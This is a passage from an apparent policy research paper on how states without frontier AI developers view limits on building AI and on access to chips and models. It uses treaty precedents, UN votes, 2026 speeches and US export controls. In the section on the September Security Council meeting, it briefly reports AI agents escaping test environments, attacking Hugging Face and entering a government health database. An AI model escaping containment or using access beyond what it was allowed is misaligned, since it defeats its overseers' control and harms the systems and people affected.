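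The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a weaker precedent on access to technology. Its preamble preserves the existing right to peaceful nuclear energy but doesn't relax any export controls, and Article 3 requires members to maintain the IAEA inspections they had already accepted. Countries that had no nuclear weapons and wanted none also gave up little by voting for the treaty, whereas a ban on training better AI models would take away their chance to buy access to those models.

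Non-nuclear states continue to ask for limits on the nuclear powers. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), 118 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, in 2025 to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Nine voted against and 44 abstained. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors these votes, records another 2025 resolution in favour of assuring non-nuclear states that nobody will use nuclear weapons against them. The full Assembly passed it by 120 votes to none, with 60 abstentions. Neither resolution is binding, and both concern the use of weapons more than their number or quality.

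### The suppliers' club

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After the test, the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their sales, and their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The group keeps one list of items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and fuel, and another of items with other industrial uses, such as certain machine tools. A non-nuclear state that wants items from the nuclear list must normally accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities. Members agree on the group's guidelines by consensus, not by treaty, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

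The main complaint is that a group of sellers has narrowed a right that the NPT gives to buyers. A country can keep its promise under Article II, admit inspectors and still be refused equipment, especially for enriching uranium, with nowhere to appeal. Iran Daily's *International agreements as...* makes a version of this complaint, saying that non-nuclear states meet suspicion when they pursue peaceful technology, despite Article IV. Iran is a poor test case because the IAEA's governing board found in 2005 that it had broken its inspection agreement, which gave suppliers grounds for suspicion that they would not have had with most other buyers.

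The group's treatment of India supports the complaint better. Under US pressure, the suppliers exempted India in 2008 from the rule requiring inspections of all nuclear activities. India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, but it agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military programme and open the civilian ones to inspectors. It still received trade terms that the suppliers' rules denied to any other state outside the treaty, largely because it was a big market and a useful partner. A government that depends on imported AI chips could reasonably conclude that its relationship with the supplier may matter as much as its safety record.

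However, only five of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 48 members have nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil objected to nuclear export controls for many years before joining in the 1990s. Once a country has technology to sell, or wants recognition as a responsible supplier, it may come to value controls it used to resent. The same could happen with AI in chip-supplying countries such as Japan and the Netherlands.

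### Access disputes under equal bans

The dispute over nuclear exports could have arisen because the NPT lets some members have nuclear weapons but not others. The biological and chemical weapons treaties help test this explanation because they ban the weapons for all members.

Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives members a similar right. It also bars them from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their treaty obligations and would hamper trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes.

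A separate group of exporters, the Australia Group, already existed when states signed the chemical treaty. Governments formed it in 1985 because Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and had bought some of the ingredients and equipment from Western companies. The group now consists of 42 states and the European Union. Its members coordinate their export licences for chemicals, dangerous microbes and equipment such as large fermenters, which can make vaccines or biological weapons.

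Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and other developing countries have argued that the treaties should determine who may buy these goods, and that treaty members in good standing shouldn't face additional controls from a group they can't join. Australia Group members reply that requiring a licence is different from refusing one, and that they use export licences to meet their treaty obligation not to help anyone acquire the weapons. Both sides can cite the treaties, which promise trade and forbid such help but don't specify who decides in doubtful cases.

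This dispute has made inspections harder to agree on. From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. Many developing countries wanted it to include firmer promises on technology. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would catch few cheats and would put biodefence work, commercial secrets and export controls at risk. The convention still has no inspectorate.

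More than twenty years later, equal bans on the weapons had still not settled who could buy the equipment. In the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), a majority welcomed a proposed mechanism to put Article X fully into practice and a call for a plan of action on Article XI. An AI treaty that capped everyone's training runs at the same level would therefore probably leave importers arguing about chip licences.

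Equal treatment seems to have done more to limit states that already had the weapons. In July 2023 the United States became the last declared possessor of chemical weapons to finish destroying its declared stockpile. But by then the major powers thought these weapons had little military value, and few would say the same of frontier AI.

### How states voted on peaceful uses

In 2021, China brought the dispute over access before the General Assembly with the first version of the resolution described above, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological technology together. In the 2024 text, which doesn't mention AI, the Assembly objects to "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports for peaceful purposes, especially to developing countries. It urges governments not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations, though a state could vote for the resolution without changing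 any export licences. The Assembly also encourages further talks, which might lead to guiding principles.

In 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It adopted a second version in December 2022. In December 2024 the vote was 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions. Support had grown by 27 votes in three years, while the number of votes against stayed the same. Part of the growth may reflect attendance, because 19 more states took part in 2024 and the 2021 vote fell on Christmas Eve.

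The Assembly adopted the resolution for a fourth time in early December 2026, as 万 and 曹 reported in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026). China's foreign ministry said the resolution had again passed by a large majority and presented it as a rejection of abusive export controls at a time when AI was widening the gap between rich and poor countries.

The resolution passed the First Committee in November 2024 by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions, according to the full roll call published by the UN General Assembly. Of the 54 African countries, 48 voted in favour, Côte d'Ivoire and Madagascar abstained, and four did not vote. Madagascar later said that it had meant to vote in favour. Latin America and the Caribbean split, with 13 in favour, 15 abstaining and Argentina against. Few other developing countries opposed the resolution, apart from Türkiye, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and several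 states in eastern and south-eastern Europe.

The committee also voted separately on the sentence that complains of undue export restrictions, and that vote is better evidence of what states think about access limits. The committee kept the sentence by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions. Brazil, Iran, Myanmar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates abstained on it but then supported the resolution. Another 11 states that supported the resolution had not voted on the sentence, so the drop from 102 votes for the resolution to 87 for the sentence overstates the doubts about it. India voted against both the sentence and the paragraph that encourages further talks, then abstained on the resolution.

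The table compares these positions with each state's position on the nuclear ban in 2017. India is the only state in the table with nuclear weapons.

| State | Nuclear ban, 2017 | Sentence on export restrictions, 2024 | Whole resolution, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | For | For | For |
| Kenya | For | Did not vote | For |
| United Arab Emirates | For | Abstained | For |
| Brazil | For | Abstained | For |
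| Mexico | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| Austria | For | Against | Against |
| Germany | Stayed away | Against | Against |
| India | Stayed away | Against | Abstained |

South Africa wants a strict limit on possessors and fewer restrictions on buyers, as the divergence hypothesis predicts. Most of the states that supported the 2024 resolution had also voted for the nuclear ban, so this pattern is common among developing countries. Austria and about a dozen other states, including Ireland and New Zealand, supported the ban but opposed the complaint about export controls. These states seem to want strict limits on both possessors and buyers. Germany, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, supported neither the ban nor the complaint.

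Lacking the dangerous technology is therefore a fairly poor predictor of how a state votes, and membership of a suppliers' club predicts the 2024 vote much better. Of the 42 states in the Australia Group, 40 voted against the resolution and two, India and Mexico, abstained. Wealth and alliances may explain some of this, since most members are rich and many are allies of the United States. But Austria, Ireland and Switzerland also voted against the resolution, and they have no military alliance with the United States.

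Whether a state hosts a frontier AI developer predicts its vote no better. By Schwab and colleagues' test, the United States was the only host among the 53 opponents, while China, which also hosts frontier developers, wrote the resolution. If states divide over chips as they did over this resolution, Germany and Kenya will be on opposite sides.

China's sponsorship makes the votes harder to interpret. Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry as calling the resolution a priority of China's Global Security Initiative, a diplomatic programme. China is also a target of American export controls. Some governments may have supported the resolution to please Beijing or opposed it to avoid helping Beijing. India had long complained about technology denial before it joined the Australia Group in 2018, so either its membership or its rivalry with China could explain its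 votes.

### Strict limits that states accepted for themselves

The record also contains strong evidence that states without a dangerous technology do not want loose access to it. *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article VI* counts 191 states that have joined the NPT, including the five nuclear powers. The other 186, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Almost all of them have also agreed to IAEA inspections.

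States without nuclear weapons pushed for limits themselves rather than simply giving in to the superpowers. Ireland began campaigning against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on the subject. Latin American states agreed to ban nuclear weapons from their region in 1967, a year before the NPT opened for signature. States in the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia later did the same. The General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records a vote of 171 to 3 for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East.

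Many states accepted stricter inspections after the Gulf War of 1991, when it emerged that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors. The IAEA drew up an optional agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Most states have not made stricter inspections conditional on disarmament by the nuclear powers, but at least one has. Brazil has refused the Protocol, arguing that non-nuclear states should accept no new restrictions until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament.

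Developing countries have also accepted limits on trade with countries outside a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members may not sell the more dangerous listed chemicals to non-members. The convention has 193 members, so the rule now excludes almost no states, but it gave importers a reason to join. Scher and colleagues' proposed AI treaty would create the same incentive by restricting access to chips instead of chemicals.

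Self-interest explains much of this restraint. A country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do too, and inspections let it check that they have. Germany and Japan could also rely on American protection. The harm from lost access (*b* in the illustrative model) was small, because few economies needed anything that only a weapons programme could supply. Advanced AI is different in this respect, so these states would probably be less willing to accept strict limits on their access to AI than their acceptance of the NPT suggests.

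How a limit is set and enforced also seems to matter. Most non-nuclear states accepted a strict rule when a treaty set it, their neighbours were under the same duty and an international agency checked compliance. Many object when exporters decide case by case. In the resolution on peaceful uses, the majority affirms that stopping proliferation is necessary and says universal, non-discriminatory agreements are the best way to do it. If developing countries took the same view of AI, they might accept quite strict controls on who can hold chips or weights, provided they had a say in how those controls were run. The illustrative model's *a* would then miss the main point in dispute, which is who decides, because it measures only how strict the controls are.

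### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspections depend on measuring materials. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors weigh what a country has and ask about any that is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing, and the copy can cross a border in hours. Experience with nuclear inspections is therefore a better guide to controls on AI chips, which are physical objects, than to controls on weights.

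The NPT could promise states reactors while forbidding bombs because civilian and military uses can be told apart. The separation was never complete, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium to about 5% for a power station can also enrich it to 90% for a weapon, but inspectors can measure the enrichment. They have no similar measure for a general-purpose AI model, because the same weights serve civilian and dangerous uses. A right of access modelled on the NPT's Article IV might therefore oblige suppliers to share the same models that an AI treaty was meant to contain.

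States without frontier developers might find more support for limits on AI development than non-nuclear states found for disarmament. A nuclear power that disarms gives up weapons it relies on to deter attack, but the United States and China could keep all their existing models under a cap on future training runs. Some frontier developers have also asked for limits, whereas no nuclear power asked for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

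Biological weapons are a closer match for model weights. Microbes reproduce, a small sample can start a large stock, and the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore restricts microbes and toxins by purpose, forbidding members to keep types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no inspectors, so purpose is very hard to check. The Soviet Union helped launch the convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia did not acknowledge until 1992.

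## What governments have said and signed at the United Nations

Roll calls on weapons treaties record which limits each government supported, but governments' positions on AI are found mostly in speeches and signatures. Many of these date from September 2026, when world leaders met in New York for the UN's annual General Debate. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements, compared with only five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

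On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France convened it, arguing that AI gives more people the expertise to do harm with computers, microbes and chemicals. Two months earlier, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

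The United States and China, the two states that host frontier developers, took opposite positions on global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Donald Trump dismissed worries about AI risk as a "hoax", according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The two countries had still reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

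These positions are the closest thing to a baseline for the divergence hypothesis, which concerns what other states would add to the rules that the United States and China would write alone. As long as the United States rejects international controls, even a modest international testing requirement would add to those rules.

### Pakistan's condition for slowing down

Pakistan came closest to the position the hypothesis predicts. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that people must keep control of AI at every stage of design, development and integration. He said this control included limiting the speed and nature of AI systems' future capabilities (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

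Read literally, this goes further than requiring a test before release, because it covers which capabilities developers may create and how fast. But Dar didn't propose a threshold or a body to set one. He may have meant only that people, not AI systems, should decide how quickly AI improves, which few governments would dispute.

Dar was more specific about access. Earlier in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed slowing frontier development. Dar said Pakistan took such calls seriously but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He warned that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held the others back, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion. In *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) chose the line about gatekeeping to represent his speech.

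The illustrative model cannot represent this argument, because it assigns each limit a separate burden. Dar made one limit conditional on the other. If the leading developers slow down and everyone else can still buy chips and download models, the gap narrows. If export controls tighten at the same time, the leaders still extend their advantage, but more slowly. A government could therefore support a slowdown in the first case and oppose it in the second.

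He also said that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, decisions about them could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted open forums under the UN in which every state could take part. Pakistan has made much the same complaint about the exporters' groups that control chemical and biological equipment.

Dar listed cyberattacks by non-state actors among the dangers that AI makes worse. Geo News' account does not report him asking for tighter limits on who may obtain powerful models, which would be one way to address this diffusion risk.

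Pakistan called for access to AI before it expressed openness to slower frontier development. In September 2025 its defence minister warned the Security Council against a "technological monopoly" and asked for a ban on applications without meaningful human control, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). In November 2026 Pakistan argued at the Council for human control of nuclear decisions, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). Both proposals would limit the use of AI. Pakistan's openness to slower frontier development seems to have been a response to an American company's proposal.

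Pakistan is also unusual among states without a frontier developer because it has nuclear weapons and is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative that Dar praised in the same speech. Complaints about Western gatekeeping serve China's interests, so some of Dar's emphasis may reflect that partnership.

### The Call for Control

Speeches are hard to compare because each government chooses its own words. All the signatories of the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, the leaders' appeal of 21 September, accepted the same text, which contains three demands.

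1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluation.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

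The first demand is a mild limit on building AI. The leaders don't specify who should make the tests mandatory or what should happen to a model that fails. Under the third demand, a model that crossed a threshold would trigger a meeting, and the developer could presumably continue training during the talks. A cap on training compute, by contrast, would forbid training runs above the cap from the day it took effect.

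The timing of the test is another weakness. The leaders justify their appeal partly by citing AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment, so the damage came during testing, before a rule about release would have applied. Preventing that kind of accident requires a limit on what developers train, or on the conditions under which they may run it at all.

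At the Security Council two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for more than the leaders had. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His condition applies to building systems, while the Call's test applies mostly to selling them. Altman may not have wanted a government to enforce his principle strictly. Even so, signing the Call is poor evidence that a government wants tighter limits on building than frontier developers say they want, though it is better evidence that the government differs with the White House.

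The appeal, led by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, drew a similar complaint from Norwegian critics. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) quoted the professor Morten Goodwin as saying that the appeal had no real power.

#### The clause on access

The leaders' clause about not widening the gap between countries protects access to "the benefits of AI" but does not mention models, weights or chips, so it supports the other half of the divergence hypothesis less than it seems to. An American official could argue that Kenya enjoys those benefits whenever a Kenyan hospital pays for an online AI service, even if Kenya cannot import the chips to run one.

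The second demand is more concrete and would give poorer countries access to evaluation and expertise. A ministry with its own evaluators could check a vendor's claims about a model before buying it, though this would not loosen any export control.

The vagueness probably helped the Call collect signatures. In the 2024 vote on peaceful uses of technology, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates supported the resolution that criticised export restrictions, while Germany, Ireland and Türkiye opposed it. All seven signed the Call, but some probably would not have if its clause on access had been about chip licences.

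#### Who signed

The appeal started with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The 22 included both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the president of the European Commission. The next day Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission. That was about a tenth of the UN's members, though the list has remained open and the total may be higher now.

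Eleven of the 20 original countries are in Europe, not counting Türkiye. Kenya and South Africa are the only African ones, and none is in Latin America or South Asia. The President of Finland can reasonably present this as support from several continents, but the countries aren't representative of states without a frontier developer.

The most informative signatures come from countries other than rich American allies. Kenya and South Africa have little computing power and would lose almost nothing if a test delayed a model's release. The Emirates have more at stake, because strict limits on training would reduce demand for their data centres. A test before release doesn't reduce that demand, and it may make customers trust the product more. The Emirates' signature is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a compute cap. The same is true of Singapore, a wealthy trading state with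 good reason to want products that its banks and ministries can rely on. The list also includes a Central Asian leader, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan.

None of the original signatories hosts a frontier developer, but by the same test neither do the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India, which also did not sign at first. The list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that lacking a frontier developer makes a government favour testing. The four governments that held back did not necessarily disagree. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement himself during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, with a single set of principles and standards.

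On 9 November France published its own appeal, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Call as groundwork and says advanced AI should be safe, secure, useful and "widely available to all". Its first commitment is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. Requiring that people be able to switch a system off limits how it can be built, so in this respect the Paris text goes further than the leaders' appeal. But the French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, objected that the Paris text was too weak.

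### Nigeria, Argentina and India

Of the African speeches, Nigeria's argued most sharply against focusing on AI's dangers. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice-President Kashim Shettima, speaking on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. He accepted that people could use AI to wage war but emphasized what it could do for healthcare, education, farming, government and productivity.

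Shettima's speech fits the illustrative model's case of a government that gives frontier risk little weight. But he did not reject any particular rule in the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote. The speech is evidence about priorities, but it is weak evidence of opposition to mandatory testing, because a government can refuse to let fear set its own technology policy and still welcome tests of American models before Nigerians use them.

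Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued that government control of AI innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He said Argentina would limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents, offer tax incentives, and promise not to regulate in advance.

Milei was promising light rules in the hope that developers would move to Argentina, which could become one of the havens for unsafe training that advocates of compute caps fear. Developers' ability to accept the offer would depend on how many advanced chips reached the country, so his speech also lends a little support to the argument that limits on building AI need limits on access.

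His principle seems to count against export controls too, since they also let governments decide what others can create. Yet Argentina was the only country in Latin America and the Caribbean to vote against the 2024 resolution on peaceful uses. Its alignment with Washington may explain that vote better than its views on regulation.

India's position differs from both. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said, "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem". He meant this to include developing its own models and choosing how to deploy them according to national goals. A uniform cap on training would conflict with that right once an Indian developer approached the cap, but testing might not if India could do it.

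A year earlier, an Indian diplomat had told the Security Council that AI governance should address risks, build trust, promote innovation and make the benefits accessible to all (George 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). India has not dismissed the risks as Milei did, but it seems to want room for its own industry, roughly as theory predicts for a state that hopes to reach the frontier. Jaishankar also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South, which puts India among the states that expect to supply AI as well as receive it.

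### Requests for technology and for a voice

Several governments said little about limits on AI. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, did not want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access to modern technologies. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits of AI.

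The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported a proposed fund for building countries' capacity and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, made the same link and wanted more of the processing done in Africa. Minerals could give bargaining power to states that have no chips or models to offer, although neither minister threatened to withhold them in the remarks that Jahangir and Hendrix report.

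The requests in these speeches are mainly for supply, which an exporting government could provide without dropping any licence requirement. The access half of the divergence hypothesis is about permission, so the speeches are only indirectly relevant to it.

Other remarks were about who writes the rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". At the Security Council, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". According to Dunya News, she also didn't want them simply to receive standards written by others. Lamola asked for an African stake in the rules on both AI development and deployment.

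A government that demands a voice in AI rule-making could hold almost any view about red lines. Given that voice, Mottley might ask for a ban on superintelligence, free access to every model, or both. Such speeches show that many governments think there are too few rule-makers now. That is a complaint about procedure, and it leaves open what those governments would change.

#### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

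Governments had already discussed these questions in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum in Geneva. It drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called there for globally harmonised rules and expressed concern about the concentration of AI power in a few countries and companies (Pakistan Today, *UN chief calls for global AI rules*, 2026).

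The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, listed seven priorities in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. The organisation wants developing countries to control the data that others use to train models, and to get more finance for infrastructure. It also wants mandatory technology transfer, and open-source AI that countries can adapt to their own languages and use without depending on one supplier.

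The document's request for open-source AI conflicts most clearly with a limit on access. Open-source AI normally comes with downloadable weights, so a ban on publishing the weights of capable models would rule out the best open-source models. Mandatory technology transfer goes further than looser export controls because it would require suppliers to share technology they could otherwise keep.

None of the South Centre's seven priorities is a limit on AI development. The nearest is a request that poorer countries take a real part in setting safety approaches and evaluation frameworks, and elsewhere the South Centre says it wants them to have institutions that can test and verify AI systems. This overlaps with the leaders' second demand in September. But the South Centre also wants regulation to be compatible between countries without being uniform, which is hard to reconcile with a single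 worldwide cap on training.

#### The New Delhi summit

By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the India-AI Impact Summit's declaration about access, more than four times as many as Stanciuc counted for the Call. The summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February, was the first of the international AI summits in the Global South. It was not a UN meeting, but Guterres attended and many of the same governments sent delegations.

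A South Centre policy brief describes the New Delhi declaration's seven themes, which include democratising AI resources (the first), access for social empowerment, and "secure and trusted AI". The declaration stresses open-source AI and takes note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to promote access to the basic resources for building and using AI. Governments in New Delhi therefore treated diffusion as something to encourage, while supporters of a diffusion-side red line see it as a danger to contain.

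Companies made two commitments at the summit: to improve understanding of how people use AI and to test models better across languages and cultures. Neither commitment restricts what a developer may build.

The difference between 92 signatures and 21 shouldn't count for too much. The declaration's practical measures are largely voluntary, so signing it required little. The leaders' appeal put pressure on American companies that the US government was defending. The declaration had also gathered its signatures over a few weeks, and the appeal over a day. A government that signed only the New Delhi text may have had no objection to testing.

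In New Delhi, Guterres also called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. At the prices Scher and colleagues give, the whole fund would buy about 96,000 H100s, roughly as many as a single large frontier model may need for training. Spread across more than a hundred countries, the chips would support much local work with existing models but no frontier developer.

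### What civil society asked for

Some groups from the Global South asked for both halves of the divergence hypothesis more plainly than any government except Pakistan. The Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, urged governments at the Geneva meeting to agree on red lines for AI applications that are incompatible with human rights and democracy, and to discuss moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, according to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*. The red lines would limit how AI is used, while the moratoria could also limit its development, depending on which risks count as unacceptable.

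With another coalition, the Alliance asked for investment in global public computing power and an end to corporate impunity. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) also demands "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations. Under this principle, all states share a duty, but those with more wealth or more responsibility for the problem should do more.

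Applied to AI red lines, this principle could write the divergence hypothesis into law. The United States and China might accept strict limits on training, while other members faced lighter limits and received help with access. The principle would suit compute caps better than bans on dangerous capabilities, because such bans work poorly with exceptions.

The coalitions' statements show that combining strict limits on building AI with broad access to it has supporters outside rich countries, who might influence a government later. The statements are not evidence of what governments want. Activists and ministries in the same country often disagree, and some governments earn money from the extraction of data, labour and minerals that the coalitions criticise.

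### The positions side by side

The table classifies the 31 states mentioned above that have no frontier developer. For building limits, "tighter" means a state asked for tests, common evaluation or slower development, and "resists" means it spoke against such limits or a risk-first approach. For access limits, "looser" means a state objected to restrictions. "Supply" means it asked for technology, money or shared infrastructure, and "benefits" means it expressed only a general wish that AI should benefit all countries.

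| State | Building limits | Access limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Tighter, on conditions | Looser |
| Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates | Tighter (testing) | Benefits |
| South Africa | Tighter (testing) | Benefits |
| Türkiye | Tighter (testing, and a UN convention on AI) | Benefits |
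| France | Tighter (common evaluation) | Benefits, with a warning about spread |
| United Kingdom | Unclear (common standards) | Silent |
| Japan | Unclear (an existing code of conduct) | Silent |
| South Korea | Silent | Supply |
| Bangladesh | Silent | Supply |
| DR Congo | Silent | Supply |
| Barbados | Silent | Silent |
| India | Resists limits on its own models | Benefits |
| Nigeria | Resists | Silent |
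| Argentina | Resists | Silent |

The codes for the 18 states in the second row are based only on their signatures. South Africa and Türkiye also signed, and in their speeches South Africa demanded an African role and Türkiye's President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called for a UN convention.

Of the 31 states in the table, 22 lean towards tighter limits on building AI and three resist them. But 20 of the 22 are in the table because they signed an appeal for testing. Of the other 11 states, only Pakistan and France lean towards tighter limits. The count of 22 therefore reflects how the states were selected more than the views of states without a frontier developer in general.

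Pakistan is the only state that both leaned towards tighter building limits and objected to restrictions on access. The number of states supporting the whole hypothesis rises from one to 22 if the clause about not widening the gap in benefits counts as a request for looser access limits. One is probably too low, since diplomats rarely attack a supplier's licensing rules in a joint appeal. But 22 is surely too high, because Germany and Ireland voted against a complaint about export restrictions only two years earlier, and nothing in the Call suggests that they have changed their position.

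No state in the table asked for tighter limits on access, although France came close when it warned that dangerous expertise was spreading. This is only weak evidence against the possibility that states without a frontier developer want strict limits of both kinds. Governments that favour export controls can apply them at home, and they seldom announce their support at the UN, where most of the audience are potential buyers.

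A state's silence about limits on AI development is just as hard to interpret. Jahangir and Hendrix quote only a few sentences from each speech, so a state coded as silent may have discussed the subject in a passage they didn't quote. A government may also have no view, or may prefer not to annoy the United States or China. Bangladesh could care a great deal about frontier risk and still spend its few minutes on technology transfer, since it would benefit from safer frontier AI even if it didn't raise the issue.

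The governments that did speak gave up little by doing so. No signatory of the Call had to change a law, contribute money or forgo a purchase. Kenya can ask for mandatory testing knowing that the duty will fall on companies in California, and Nigeria can mock paranoia without losing access to any model. The statements can still be sincere, but they show which way a government leans much better than they show how much it would sacrifice, which is what a real negotiation would depend on.

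In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the forty members of its new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre. The vote shows strong support for a common source of evidence, but it does not show where states stand on red lines.

A more informative vote would be easy to arrange. As Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker, any member can put a resolution to the Assembly at any time. He doubted that the latest developments would change much at the UN in the short run, and thought it would be extremely hard to win American support for a larger UN role. But the Assembly can hold a roll-call vote without American support. A government could propose a resolution calling for a cap on training, with a separate paragraph opposing restrictions on chip exports. The Assembly could vote on that paragraph separately,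 as it did with the complaint about export restrictions in 2024, and Bangladesh and Germany would then have to take a position on both the cap and the export restrictions.

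## How states reacted when access to chips and models was restricted

In January 2025, June 2026 and November 2026, the United States restricted chips or models that other governments wanted to use. Those governments had more at stake then than in their UN speeches. Each restriction is a rough natural experiment that shows how governments respond when an outside event changes their access. If states without a frontier developer value access highly, they should be willing to pay for it, accept conditions or build a substitute.

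### Chip quotas for most of the world

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, days before it left office. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) explains that companies would generally need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere except 18 allies of the United States, and that most countries would have a quota of total processing power. The United States had never set national quotas of this kind.

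Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* names Germany, France, Japan, Canada and Norway among the favoured allies. China, Russia, Iran and other adversaries could buy almost nothing. The rest of the world fell into a middle group, including Kenya, India, the United Arab Emirates and two close American partners, Israel and Singapore.

The Diplomat puts the quota for a country in the middle group at about 50,000 of Nvidia's top training chips over three years, which Washington could double under certain conditions. Elon Musk's xAI had recently completed a single data centre with 100,000. At the prices Scher and colleagues give, 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.6 billion. The quota would therefore hardly have mattered to Rwanda, but it could have stopped the Emirates from building what they planned.

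Companies in the middle group could apply for an allowance outside the quota once their government had reached an agreement with the United States. The allowance would keep their clusters about 12 months behind the size that American officials thought the most advanced models would need. The companies could not use the chips to train frontier models, and American cloud companies could not let customers in these countries train them either.

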